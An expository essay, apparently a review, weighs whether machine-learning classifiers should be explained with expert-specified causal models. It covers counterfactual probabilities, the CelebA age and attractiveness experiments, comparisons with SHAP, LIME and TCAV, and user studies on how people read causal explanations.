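# Should machine learning decisions be explained with causal models specified by experts?

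## Explaining a classifier with a second model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine learning systems. Many of its methods deal with classifiers, which are programs that sort each case into one of a few categories. A classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" or "refuse", or photographs of faces into "young" or "old". It learns its sorting rule from examples. In the systems that need explaining, that rule is a long calculation using a very large number of learned weights. A person could follow every step and still not find out why the classifier put two cases in different categories.

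Suppose such a classifier labels a photograph of a thirty-five-year-old man "old", and he asks why. The input was a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for colour. A complete and correct answer would list those numbers and the operations on them, but it wouldn't help him understand the decision. No single pixel means anything to him, and the same pixel can show his temple in one picture and the wall behind him in the next. He wants an answer in terms of grey hair, glasses or wrinkles, none of which the input lists. The problem is milder for a refused loan, because the applicant already understands income, debts and years in the job, though the rule that combines them may be just as unreadable.

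The common way to explain a complex classifier is to build a second, simpler model that describes what it does. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a separate model to explain it because people cannot understand it. They call this second model the explanation model and define it as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". The classifier is then the explained model, and the person who asks for an explanation is the explainee, a term Miller (2017) uses in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation. "Post-hoc" methods, which build the second model after training and leave the classifier unchanged, dominate current practice, according to *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning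 Models* (2026). Somebody has to choose the explanation model, and the explainee's beliefs about the classifier will depend on that choice.

### Faithfulness and understandability

One demand on an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it correctly describes how the explained model behaves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a slightly stronger definition: how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. When the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions, researchers can easily run both models on the same cases and count how often they agree, a measure many papers call fidelity. This measure assumes that two models with the same outputs also reach them in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation model is an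 approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their task, or for inputs like theirs.

Understandability is the degree to which a particular person can grasp an explanation and draw the right conclusions from it, so it varies from person to person. But Miller's survey finds some regularities in what people want. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect one or two causes selected from many, and find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause.

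An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, people can misread an explanation that states its content plainly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with every word shaded according to its importance, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The shading gave the answer, but the 7,500 ratings also shifted with irrelevant factors, including the word's length, its capitalisation and how far the participant had got in the experiment. The researchers had drawn the importance scores at random, so flaws in an explanation method could not have caused these shifts. Word length still mattered when they repeated the study with scores from a real attribution method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023)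 reproduced several of the effects on Wikipedia texts. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the influence of word length, so at least part of the problem is how the explanation is presented.

An explanation can please and even help its users while being false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words, and their own decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's output. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a more realistic case. They built explanations that agreed closely with a classifier's outputs but hid its biases, and their user study with domain experts showed that such explanations can mislead people into trusting the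 classifier.

### The parts of the set-up

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) try to meet both demands using an explanation model with causal structure. Their framework is a useful guide to the whole subject because most rival proposals alter or drop one of its parts.

The first part is the model being explained, h. It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a verdict ŷ. They don't assume anything about how h works, or that it is accurate. Because h may be wrong, they distinguish its verdict from the fact it is supposed to match. For example, h can return "young" for a person who is old.

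The concept vocabulary z is the set of meaningful variables used to state the explanation. In the demonstration, the inputs come from CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. The vocabulary is a few of those labels, such as being young, having grey hair and wearing glasses. Being young is therefore both a concept in z and a possible output of h, and the two can differ for the same photograph.

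The third part is a mapping, x = α(z, w), which turns a list of concept values, z, into an input, x, that h can process. For faces, α is an image generator. Five or ten concepts cannot determine every detail of a photograph, so α also takes w, which represents everything the vocabulary leaves out, such as the background. The framework requires that z and w be independent. If hats were left in w, and people with grey hair wore more hats, then changing hair colour while holding w fixed would produce pictures that misrepresent what else changes with hair colour.

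The last part is M, a causal model, specified by experts, of how the concepts influence one another. For example, it records that age affects hair colour but not the reverse.

With all four in place, we can start from one photograph and identify its concepts and its remainder w. We change one concept, say from young to old, and use M to work out which other concepts would change as a result, and with what probability. We then use α to produce the corresponding pictures and run h on them to see how often the verdict changes. This forms a causal chain in which concepts shape the image and the image determines the verdict. The changes always start with the concepts, because editing pixels directly would break the connection to the words used to answer the explainee.

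### Causal models in miniature

An example with two variables shows what M contains. Let X be 1 for an old person and 0 for a young one, and let Y be 1 for grey hair and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is a single arrow from X to Y, which means that age influences hair colour but doesn't specify how. A structural function specifies this by determining Y from X and a background factor U, which covers everything else that affects a person's hair, such as genes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines a structural causal model generally as the variables, the background factors, one such function for each variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors.

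With two values on each side, hair can respond to age in only four ways, and U amounts to a label for which of the four applies to a given person. Let the toy population be as follows, with half of it old and the labels spread equally over old and young:

| How hair responds to age | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 60% |
| Grey if old, not if young | 30% |
| Grey at any age | 10% |
| Grey if young, not if old | 0% |

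The model is now fully specified, so any question about age and hair has a numerical answer. The zero in the last row came from someone who knows about hair, not from a survey. An expert-specified causal model is a structural causal model whose graph and functions rest at least partly on such domain knowledge.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. Researchers write do(Y = 1) for setting Y to 1, which differs from observing that Y = 1. In the toy population, 40 per cent of the old and 10 per cent of the young have grey hair, so a person seen to have grey hair is old with probability 0.8. If we dyed everybody's hair grey, grey hair would not be evidence of age, and the probability would fall to 0.5.

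A counterfactual goes a step further. It takes something that has already happened and asks how it would have turned out if one thing had been different. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a heated apartment. "Will it get warm if I turn the heating on?" is about an intervention. "Would it have been warm if I had kept the heating off?" is a counterfactual, and the answer has to respect what we know about the actual day. In a structural causal model this means that the background factors stay as they were while one variable changes. (The word has a second use in XAI, as Carloni and colleagues warn. There a "counterfactual explanation" is often just the smallest change to an input that flips a classifier's verdict, with no causal model behind it.)

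The counterfactual quantity that Bjøru and colleagues build on is the probability of sufficiency. For two yes-or-no variables it is

P(Y would be 1 if X were set to 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0)

or, in the usual notation, P(Y<sub>do(X=1)</sub> = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, gloss it with a medical case: the probability that a healthy person who was never exposed to some hazard would have fallen ill if exposed.

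For a young woman in the toy population whose hair is not grey, the probability that being old would have been sufficient to make it grey is 1/3. Since she is young and not grey, she cannot belong to the 10 per cent who are grey at any age, so she belongs to either the 60 per cent who never go grey or the 30 per cent who do so with age. If we set her age to old and keep her in the same group, her hair is grey only if she is in the second group, which has a probability of 30/(60 + 30).

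Tian and Pearl prove that the same number follows from ordinary frequencies under two assumptions. The first is that nothing distorts the comparison between old and young, such as a common cause of age and hair colour. The second, monotonicity, is that ageing never turns anyone's hair from grey to not grey, which is what the zero in the table represents. The probability of sufficiency is then the frequency of grey hair among the old minus that among the young, divided by the share of the young who are not grey: (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/3. Without monotonicity, the frequencies do not determine this probability.

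To explain a classifier, we replace Y with the classifier's output. Suppose a crude classifier h returns "old" for every picture with grey hair and "young" for every other. It returns "young" for the young woman. Had she been old, it would have returned "old" with probability 1/3, which is the probability that she would have had grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues explain a decision by giving the probability that it would have been different if a given concept had had a particular other value. They compute this probability for one photograph or average it over a group.

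The number of response patterns grows quickly with the number of causes. In the face demonstration, hair colour has two causes, age and gender, which allow 16 response patterns instead of the four allowed by a single cause. The researchers ruled out patterns such as grey hair in youth but not in old age, and gave positive probability to only five. The largest share, 0.774, belongs to people who never go grey. The researchers acknowledge that this figure reflects their use of celebrity photographs more than how hair ages. By their figures, the probability that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old is about 0.22. For a young woman, it is about 0.07.

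### The candidates

Bjøru and colleagues prefer a fully specified explanation model, and they describe fallbacks for when one isn't available. Other researchers offer further alternatives. The candidates below are ordered roughly by how much they assume about causes, with the partly open models last. The test case for each is the crude classifier that looks only at hair, and the question is whether the young woman would have got the verdict "old" if she had been old.

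The simplest option treats the concepts as independent. Changing one leaves the others unchanged, so this option needs no causal model. In the test case, when we set her age to old, her hair colour and the verdict do not change, so the answer is 0.

The most familiar surrogates are sparse or linear models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which generates many variations on one input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to those outputs, giving closer variations more influence. The feature weights are the explanation, and they hold only near that input.

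SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also gives each feature a number, and the numbers add up to the classifier's output for this case minus its average output. Each number is the change in the expected output when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over every order of revealing the features. In practice, analysts often simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* makes the common complaint that both methods mainly capture correlations. If we vary age and hair separately in the test case, either method puts all the weight on hair and none on age.

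A causal Bayesian network has the graph and the probability of each variable given its causes, but no structural functions. We can use it to predict the effects of interventions. For example, if everyone in the toy population were made old, 40 per cent would have grey hair and get the verdict "old". But we can't use it to answer the question about the young woman, because it doesn't let us hold her background fixed while changing her age. The 40 per cent includes people who are grey at any age, and we know that she is not one of them.

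That gap can be as wide as possible. Ibeling and Icard use an example in which fair coins decide X and a background factor U, and Y is 1 exactly when the two match. Whichever value X is set to, Y has a 50% chance of being 1. Experiments on X would give the same results if Y were a coin toss independent of X. But the probability of sufficiency is 1 in the first system and 0 in the second. In the first, if X and Y are both 0, then U must be 1, so setting X to 1 produces a match. Experiments can't reveal this difference because, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the probability refers to both the actual world and the altered one, while an observation or an experiment concerns one world at a time.

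A fully specified structural model closes the gap by stating the functions and the distribution of the background factors, and it gives an answer of 1/3. However, part of what it states cannot be learned from either observational or experimental data. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) likewise states that the graph and its probabilities determine the results of interventions, while the modeller may choose the counterfactual layer.

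A partially specified causal model keeps the graph and the data but leaves some or all of the functions open. If the zero is removed from the toy table, the same frequencies also fit a different population, in which 50 per cent are never grey, 40 per cent are grey only if old, and 10 per cent are grey only if young. The probability of sufficiency is then 40/90, or 4/9. This is the highest value the frequencies allow and 1/3 is the lowest, so the model returns the interval between them. An expert who can rule out some of the patterns can narrow that interval. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens such intervals using whatever partial causal knowledge is available.

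| Explanation model | What it takes as settled | Result in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts | No concept affects another | 0 |
| Linear surrogate | A weighted sum is close enough near this input | All weight on hair, none on age |
| Causal Bayesian network | The graph and its probabilities | 0.4, but for everyone and not for her |
| Fully specified structural model | The graph, the functions and the background factors | 1/3 |
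| Partially specified model | The graph, the data and perhaps some limits on the functions | Between 1/3 and 4/9 |

People who object to the expert's model tend to ask for something "simpler" or "more flexible", but a simpler model doesn't necessarily assume less. The independent model is simpler because it omits structure, such as the arrow from age to hair. Omitting that arrow means assuming that age has no direct effect on hair, which is a substantial claim about the world, and it allows the model to give a single definite number. The partially specified model is more flexible because it keeps the arrow without specifying how age affects hair. It therefore assumes less than the expert does, but gives an interval instead of a single number.

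The 0 in the first row accurately describes the crude classifier, which ignores age and uses only hair. But it does not measure how being old would have affected a person's chances. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* calls methods internally causal if they follow the direct effect of the classifier's inputs on its output, and externally causal if they follow the indirect effect of real-world concepts.

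## The case for causal models specified by experts

Bjøru and colleagues argue that the best explanation model is a fully specified structural causal model, and that subject experts should help specify it. They give several independent arguments for this.

### People hear explanations as causal

The first argument comes from Miller's survey, which starts from the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Why-questions are also contrastive, meaning that the questioner has an alternative outcome in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods, and someone asks why it labeled a picture "spider" and not "beetle". One answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer wouldn't help someone whose foil was an octopus, because octopuses also have eight limbs.

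People also seem to judge causes by imagining the foil. Miller cites an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide near a gate. To judge what the collision had caused, participants traced with their eyes the path one ball would have taken without it.

Bjøru and colleagues conclude that if people will take an explanation as a statement about causes anyway, its makers should ensure that it is true when read that way. Readers need no instructions to interpret "If this woman had been old, the classifier would probably still have called her young", whereas someone who doesn't know what a SHAP value averages will probably read it as the feature's effect.

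Some experimental evidence supports the premise that people read causes into explanations that weren't designed to convey them. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 participants in total. In the first, counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions made lay people more likely to regard the system's features as causes in the real world. This change was unjustified, because most AI systems capture only correlations. In the second experiment, the researchers pointed this out to participants in a short warning, which weakened the effect, so a causal model isn't the only remedy.

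Miller's evidence also comes mostly from people explaining things to one another. He considers it a good starting point for AI researchers, and cites an argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. Even if that is right, it leaves open which causes an explanation should mention, because a classifier's decision has causes inside the classifier as well as in the world.

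### What data cannot settle

The second argument is that counterfactuals require structural functions, which the graph and the data together do not determine. Someone has to supply these functions from elsewhere. Bjøru and colleagues think this usually takes in-depth domain knowledge, and they say there is no automated way to check the result.

The gap matters most for unusual cases. Suppose that 90 per cent of the young people in a collection of photographs are smiling, and so are 90 per cent of the old people. We pick a young man who isn't smiling and ask whether he would have smiled if he had been old. If age has no influence on anyone and 10 per cent of people never smile, he certainly would not have. If instead 80 per cent always smile, 10 per cent smile only when young and 10 per cent smile only when old, he must belong to the last group and would certainly have smiled. The two populations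 would show the same frequencies, even in an experiment that set people's ages.

Bjøru and colleagues warn of such opposite explanations. They add that a reliable explanation may be most important for rare observations, since a classifier has been trained on few similar cases.

This is a good argument for wanting more than data, but a weaker one for trusting a particular expert, because where the data are too limited to replace the expert, they are also too limited to expose the expert's mistakes. Some functional knowledge is very safe. For example, hardly anyone would dispute that ageing doesn't turn grey hair brown. But nobody knows nearly as well how age affects smiling, and an expert who supplies a function for it is guessing.

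Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the stronger claim that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation. He sorts the questions of XAI into six kinds, ranging from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would differ if the input had been different, and argues that the true model answers all six. The sufficiency claim is close to true by definition, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model's predictions. His theorem also concerns the true model, whereas an expert can only offer a candidate. Karimi recommends that the field focus on discovering concepts and causal structure, so he supports the search for a causal model more than any expert's version of it.

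### Correlations that the classifier and its explanation share

The third and most practical argument is that developers often train the classifier and build its explanation model from the same dataset. If the dataset contains a misleading correlation, both models may learn it, and the explanation will then hide the fault instead of exposing it.

Suppose most old people in a photograph collection wear ties, and the concept vocabulary includes age but not ties. An image generator trained on the collection may learn to add a tie whenever it makes a face older. If the classifier relies on ties, the explanation will wrongly attribute its decisions to age. Bjøru and colleagues describe this danger in general terms and conclude that the vocabulary has to be extensive enough. They also warn against choosing concepts based on what should guide the classifier, since that would hide unexpected behaviour.

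An expert can also rule out causal links between concepts in the vocabulary. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but Bjøru and colleagues treated that correlation as spurious and made the two independent in their causal model. Suppose they had instead learned the causal structure from the data and ended up with an arrow from age to gender. Setting a woman's age to "old" would then sometimes have produced a picture of an old man. If the classifier used gender as a clue to age, the explanation would have attributed part of gender's influence to age. Without the arrow, that influence can be attributed only to gender.

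Experts can remove only the correlations they recognise. They can do this by correcting the graph alone, so the argument supports using expert knowledge of which concepts influence which, but doesn't require anyone to write down the functions.

### The CelebA experiment

Bjøru and colleagues tested the framework on two classifiers trained on CelebA. One labels a face as young or old, and the other labels it as attractive or not. Both are 50-layer ResNets, a standard kind of image-recognition network, and both were more than 80 per cent accurate. The researchers chose a vocabulary for each classifier by looking for the CelebA labels that correlated most with the attribute it predicts. The age vocabulary includes gender, grey hair, glasses and make-up. The attractiveness vocabulary includes nose shape, eyebrow shape and whether the person is smiling.

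They drew the causal graphs with pgmpy, a software toolkit, which found pairs of concepts that depend on each other in the data. A large language model, acting as the expert, decided which way each arrow pointed. The researchers also imposed some constraints, including the independence of age and gender. They then designed all the functions in the way already described for hair colour, and estimated from the data how common each permitted response pattern was.

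StarGAN, an image-to-image network, generated the altered pictures. It takes a photograph and a list of concept values and returns a version of the photograph that matches the list but otherwise stays close to the original.

One photograph shows a young woman wearing make-up, whom the classifier correctly labelled young. The researchers generated four older versions of her, with grey hair, with glasses, with both and with neither. The classifier labelled her old in all but the last. The probability that ageing would have changed the label is therefore the probability that ageing would have given her grey hair, glasses or both.

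The full causal model gives a probability of 0.121. If the functions are not specified, the probability lies between 0.121 and 0.138. If the concepts are independent, it is 0, as in the earlier test case. A causal Bayesian network gives 0.137, but again for a slightly different question, which leaves out the hair and glasses in her photograph.

Two other questions concern groups. The first is how often ageing would have changed the result for young people whom the classifier labels as young. The second is how often make-up would have changed the result for young women without make-up whom the classifier labels as unattractive.

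| Question | Full model | Functions left open | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would this woman have got "old" if she had been old? | 0.121 | 0.121–0.138 | 0 |
| Would young people have got "old" if they had been old? | 0.972 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.966 |
| Would these women have got "attractive" with make-up? | 0.410 | 0.401–0.442 | 0.353 |

The make-up result is the best evidence for including causal structure. In the graph, make-up influences whether a nose looks pointy and whether eyebrows look arched, and a pointier nose often changes this classifier's decision. The independent model omits make-up's effect on the nose, and its estimate, 0.353, is below the whole interval. If the graph is right, no choice of functions consistent with the data could make the true value that low.

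The expert's functions contribute much less. Once the graph is fixed, the choice of functions can change the answer by at most 0.041 in any of the three rows. For the woman in the photograph, the full model's answer is at the bottom of the interval, as it was in the toy population. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that narrow intervals like these make the exact choice of model less important, but say that other questions, particularly about rare cases, may have wide intervals. The smiling example above shows that this is possible, but the experiment doesn't include such a case.

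In the second row, even the graph makes little difference, because for most people the generated older face was enough to change the decision without grey hair or glasses.

### Grey hair and arched eyebrows

A developer would probably care most about the effect of grey hair. Among 1,505 test photographs of people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, turning the hair grey was sufficient to change the label with probability 0.318 (0.580 for the 519 men and 0.181 for the 986 women). The probability was 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing make-up. Grey hair had a stronger effect for people who already wore glasses (0.814 for men and 0.400 for women), although those groups had only 43 and 15 members.

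Bjøru and colleagues suggest that a result like this could prompt a search for bias before anyone deploys the classifier, which seems right. But the result doesn't depend on the causal model. Nothing else in the age vocabulary depends on hair colour, so changing the hair changes no other concept, and the model with independent concepts would give the same numbers. The concept vocabulary and the image generator made the result possible. The researchers noticed, however, that the generator's grey-haired pictures were comparatively poor, and thought this might have influenced the results for individual faces.

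For the attractiveness classifier, they compared their probabilities with scores from TCAV, an established method. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. The concept's TCAV score is the share of pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "attractive".

By TCAV's measure, arched eyebrows were the most helpful feature to gain, with scores of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, but their probabilities of sufficiency were only 0.034 and 0.003. By that causal measure, losing a big nose helped women most (0.574), and gaining a pointy nose helped men most (0.306).

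Bjøru and colleagues propose that TCAV picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept because it learns its directions from observed pictures. In their graph, for example, make-up accompanies arched eyebrows. Another explanation for part of the gap between the two methods' results is that they count different things. A concept could raise the score for "attractive" in nearly every picture but change the classification of very few.

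That can't explain the results for removing arched eyebrows. For men, a small step away from arched eyebrows in TCAV raised the attractiveness score in about 1 per cent of pictures, while editing the pictures to remove them changed the verdict to "attractive" with probability 0.214. The two methods do disagree here, and the proposed explanation is plausible. But eyebrows are at the end of the causal graph, so the comparison is again between edited pictures and internal directions, and the expert's causal model plays no part in it.

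### What the experiment leaves unchecked

Nobody knows the right answer for any row of the table, because there is no photograph of the same woman as she would have looked had she been born forty years earlier. Although the full model's 0.121 is more precise than the interval, there is therefore no evidence that it is more accurate. Researchers would know the right answers if they invented a population, wrote its functions themselves and generated the pictures from it. Bjøru and colleagues used real photographs, and they present the result as a proof of concept, deliberately kept simple to illustrate what the framework can do. They discuss several places where the implementation breaks the framework's assumptions, but treat the effect as negligible for the examples shown.

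They also didn't test the explanations on people. Their case that the explanations are understandable rests on the plain vocabulary and the argument from Miller. They designed the framework without a particular listener in mind so that the explanations would stay faithful even when the classifier misbehaves. That is a reason to keep the listener's expectations out of the design, but they could still have asked listeners about the explanations afterwards.

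A language model served as the expert, choosing the directions of arrows between concepts that the data had already linked, and the researchers could overrule it. The researchers see getting expert knowledge from language models as an advantage, since finding human experts for every vocabulary would be slow. The experiment doesn't test whether language models are good enough at this.

Some of the arrows depend heavily on judgement. One runs from gender to smiling, which the researchers admit is arguably not a true causal process. They keep it because gender may affect smiling indirectly, through what a society expects of men and women. They say the arrow might have to be removed if the correlation came from how the photographs were selected. The data can't show which account is right, and the choice between them would change the explanations of the classifier.

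### Do people understand causal explanations better?

In the clearest early test, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained the decisions of a program that had learned by trial and error to play a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army. The researchers drew a causal graph of the game by hand, with nine variables and the agent's actions attached to the arrows. They fitted the equations to the agent's experience by regression, so the expert knowledge was in the graph and not in the equations.

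To answer a "why" question, their method finds the chain of effects that leads from the agent's action to its goal, and reports the chain's start and end. For a "why not" question, it compares two chains and reports only the differences. For example, when a player asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the answer is that it was more desirable to build a supply depot so as to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

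The study split 120 participants into four equal groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw statements about relevant variables, for example that an action was likely to increase a certain quantity. The other two saw causal explanations, one from the basic graph and the other from a more detailed version. Participants watched five clips with their group's explanations, if any, then predicted the agent's next action in each of eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

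| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, basic graph | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given basic causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those told only the relevant variables (p = 0.034). Those given detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than either group. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from watching, and even the best group was still far from predicting reliably. Participants rated the basic causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the statements about relevant variables. There was no significant difference in how well they felt they understood, or in how much they trusted the agent.

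A hand-drawn causal graph can help people predict what a system will do, but it is less clear why. The causal explanations mentioned the agent's goal, and the statements about relevant variables apparently included less about it, so knowing the goal may account for some of the gain. No group saw explanations from a graph with wrong arrows, so the results can't show that the expert's accuracy made the difference.

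Psychologists have also compared causal and counterfactual wordings of the same explanation. They asked people to try an app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Some people read that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and others read that he would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty one. In the first experiment, with 177 participants, people found the counterfactual version more helpful but predicted the app's later decisions equally well with either. In the second, people decided whether they themselves would drive, and the counterfactual version led to more accurate decisions overall.

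These experiments give some support to the counterfactual form that Bjøru and colleagues chose. They also show that people do not always learn more from the kind of explanation they prefer. But neither kind of sentence in the experiments required a structural causal model, so the results are not evidence about who should build one.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't made the evidence much clearer. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 experiment on loan decisions, found that participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations that listed features. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people who received concept-based explanations gave somewhat higher ratings when asked whether the explanations had helped them understand causality. The differences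 between groups were small, and experts' ratings were about the same as those of lay people who had seen no explanation.

The way explanations are presented may be part of the problem. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) cites a pilot study by Taschdjian in which participants liked causal explanations best as charts and least as text. Madumal and colleagues showed participants both a sentence and part of the graph, which may have helped.

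None of these studies tested whether people understand the same classifier better when it is explained with an expert-specified causal model than with a simpler alternative. For now, the claim that expert-specified models are easier to understand rests mainly on Miller's general findings and on results from one video game.

### How much other methods ask of an expert

Methods that use causal structure vary a good deal in what a person must provide. LEWIS, a method from Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), is the most similar to the framework, which borrows the form of LEWIS's contrastive explanations. As Bjøru and colleagues describe it, LEWIS works mainly on tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as income or age. It requires a causal model of those columns and the verdict the person would prefer, but no image generator. If the full model isn't available, it can calculate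 bounds. Causal Shapley values, a variant of SHAP that sets features by intervention where SHAP only reveals them, require less, because an expert only has to put the features into a rough causal order.

Drawing a whole causal graph by hand is manageable for nine variables, but Madumal and colleagues call the need to do so a weakness of their approach. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used hand-made graphs for StarCraft II and five smaller problems, and warned that drawing them by hand might become infeasible in larger domains.

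In *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers look at the parts of an image that seem to have mattered to the classifier and name what they see. An algorithm then searches the labelled data for a causal graph that connects these concepts to the classifier's decision, so no domain expert has to draw one.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does something similar for game-playing agents. Experts name the relevant quantities, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. For every ordered pair of quantities, the program estimates how much the first affects the change in the second with all the others held fixed, and draws an arrow if the estimate is clearly different from zero. In an exploratory study, experts found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategy in a small war game. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how these graphs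 compare with hand-drawn ones.

These methods reduce the expert's work but still require judgement. The arrows in CausalXRL are causal only if the list of quantities, which people wrote, includes every relevant common cause. Biswas and colleagues note that causal discovery algorithms may fail to find a unique graph and may leave the direction of some arrows undecided. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to supply the direction of arrows.

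## The case for simpler explanations

A causal model can get every link right and still give people more information than they can use. Some advocates of simpler explanations agree that an explanation should describe causes but want it to include fewer. Others doubt that it needs to describe causes in the world, and would accept a short rule or a few feature weights.

A crude classifier might label a face "old" whenever the hair is grey. An explanation pruned from the expert's causal model would say that ageing can turn hair grey and that the classifier responds to grey hair, and would leave out glasses, make-up and gender. A rule with no causal arrows would be shorter still, saying only that grey hair gets the label "old" and any other hair gets "young". Evidence that people do better with two arrows than with fourteen is not evidence that they would do as well with none, so pruning the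 causal model and dropping it need separate arguments.

### When causal information makes decisions worse

The best evidence for pruning comes from experiments in which people made worse decisions after receiving sound causal information. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. One group saw only the question, a second also read a short text about the causes of bodyweight, and a third saw the same information as a diagram with arrows.

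Of those who saw only the question, 88.8 per cent chose the diet, compared with 82.7 per cent of those given the text and 80.1 per cent of those given the diagram. With the diagram, the share choosing the weekend walk rose most, from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent, and the share choosing to avoid friends rose from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent. Both options matched causes in the diagram, at least loosely, and this match may have made weak choices look reasonable.

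The next experiment used a less familiar subject. The researchers asked 582 people what a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes should do about a Friday evening at a fast-food restaurant. Among people without diabetes, the diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 per cent. Among the 23 people who had type 2 diabetes, the share fell from 61.5 to 50.0 per cent, but the group was so small that the drop could easily be chance. The researchers then repeated the weight and diabetes questions and asked people how confident they were. The diagram made people less sure of their answers about weight, but it made people without diabetes more sure of their answers about diabetes.

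Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information can help people who are new to a subject and hinder those with experience of it. They have better evidence that it hinders decisions about familiar subjects than that it hinders people with direct experience of them. With causal information, correct answers to a question about retirement savings fell from 70.3 to 58.0 per cent, and whether participants had managed such savings made no clear difference. On a second diabetes question, correct answers among people with the disease fell from 100 to 41.7 per cent, but there were only 19 of them, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

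An inability to read diagrams can't explain the drops. On questions about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches, people who saw a diagram answered correctly 81 per cent of the time.

### Cutting the diagram down to the question

The bodyweight diagram in that study was already fairly small, so its size didn't obviously explain the problem. Two of the same researchers suspected that the cause was any information the decision didn't need. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) started from a British government map of the causes of obesity, which has more than 100 variables, and made a reduced version that was still complicated. For each question, they also drew a small diagram containing only the causes that led to the best answer. They later did the same for twelve everyday topics, including saving money, choosing a college and persuading people to vote. The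 full diagrams for these topics each had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the one the researchers had designated as best.

| Topic and number of people | No diagram | Relevant part only | Relevant part highlighted | Relevant part plus a little | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (263) | 68.3 | 84.1 | – | – | 68.1 |
| Twelve topics (300) | 59.0 | 72.5 | – | – | 60.4 |
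| Weight (253) | 65.4 | – | 75.7 | – | 61.5 |
| Twelve topics (300) | 65.8 | – | 81.1 | – | 65.1 |
| Twelve topics (400) | 54.0 | 74.6 | – | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| Twelve topics, participants chose (800) | 64.6 | 80.2 | – | 77.0 | 69.7 |

The small diagram did better than both the full diagram and no diagram each time, while the full diagram never did significantly better than no diagram. Highlighting also beat the plain full diagram, though its lead over no diagram in the weight experiment was not quite significant. *It's Complicated*, an earlier conference paper by Kleinberg and Marsh, reports the same data for the two weight experiments, so it isn't separate confirmation. It adds that the researchers reran their 2020 weight question with a new style of arrow and accuracy fell again.

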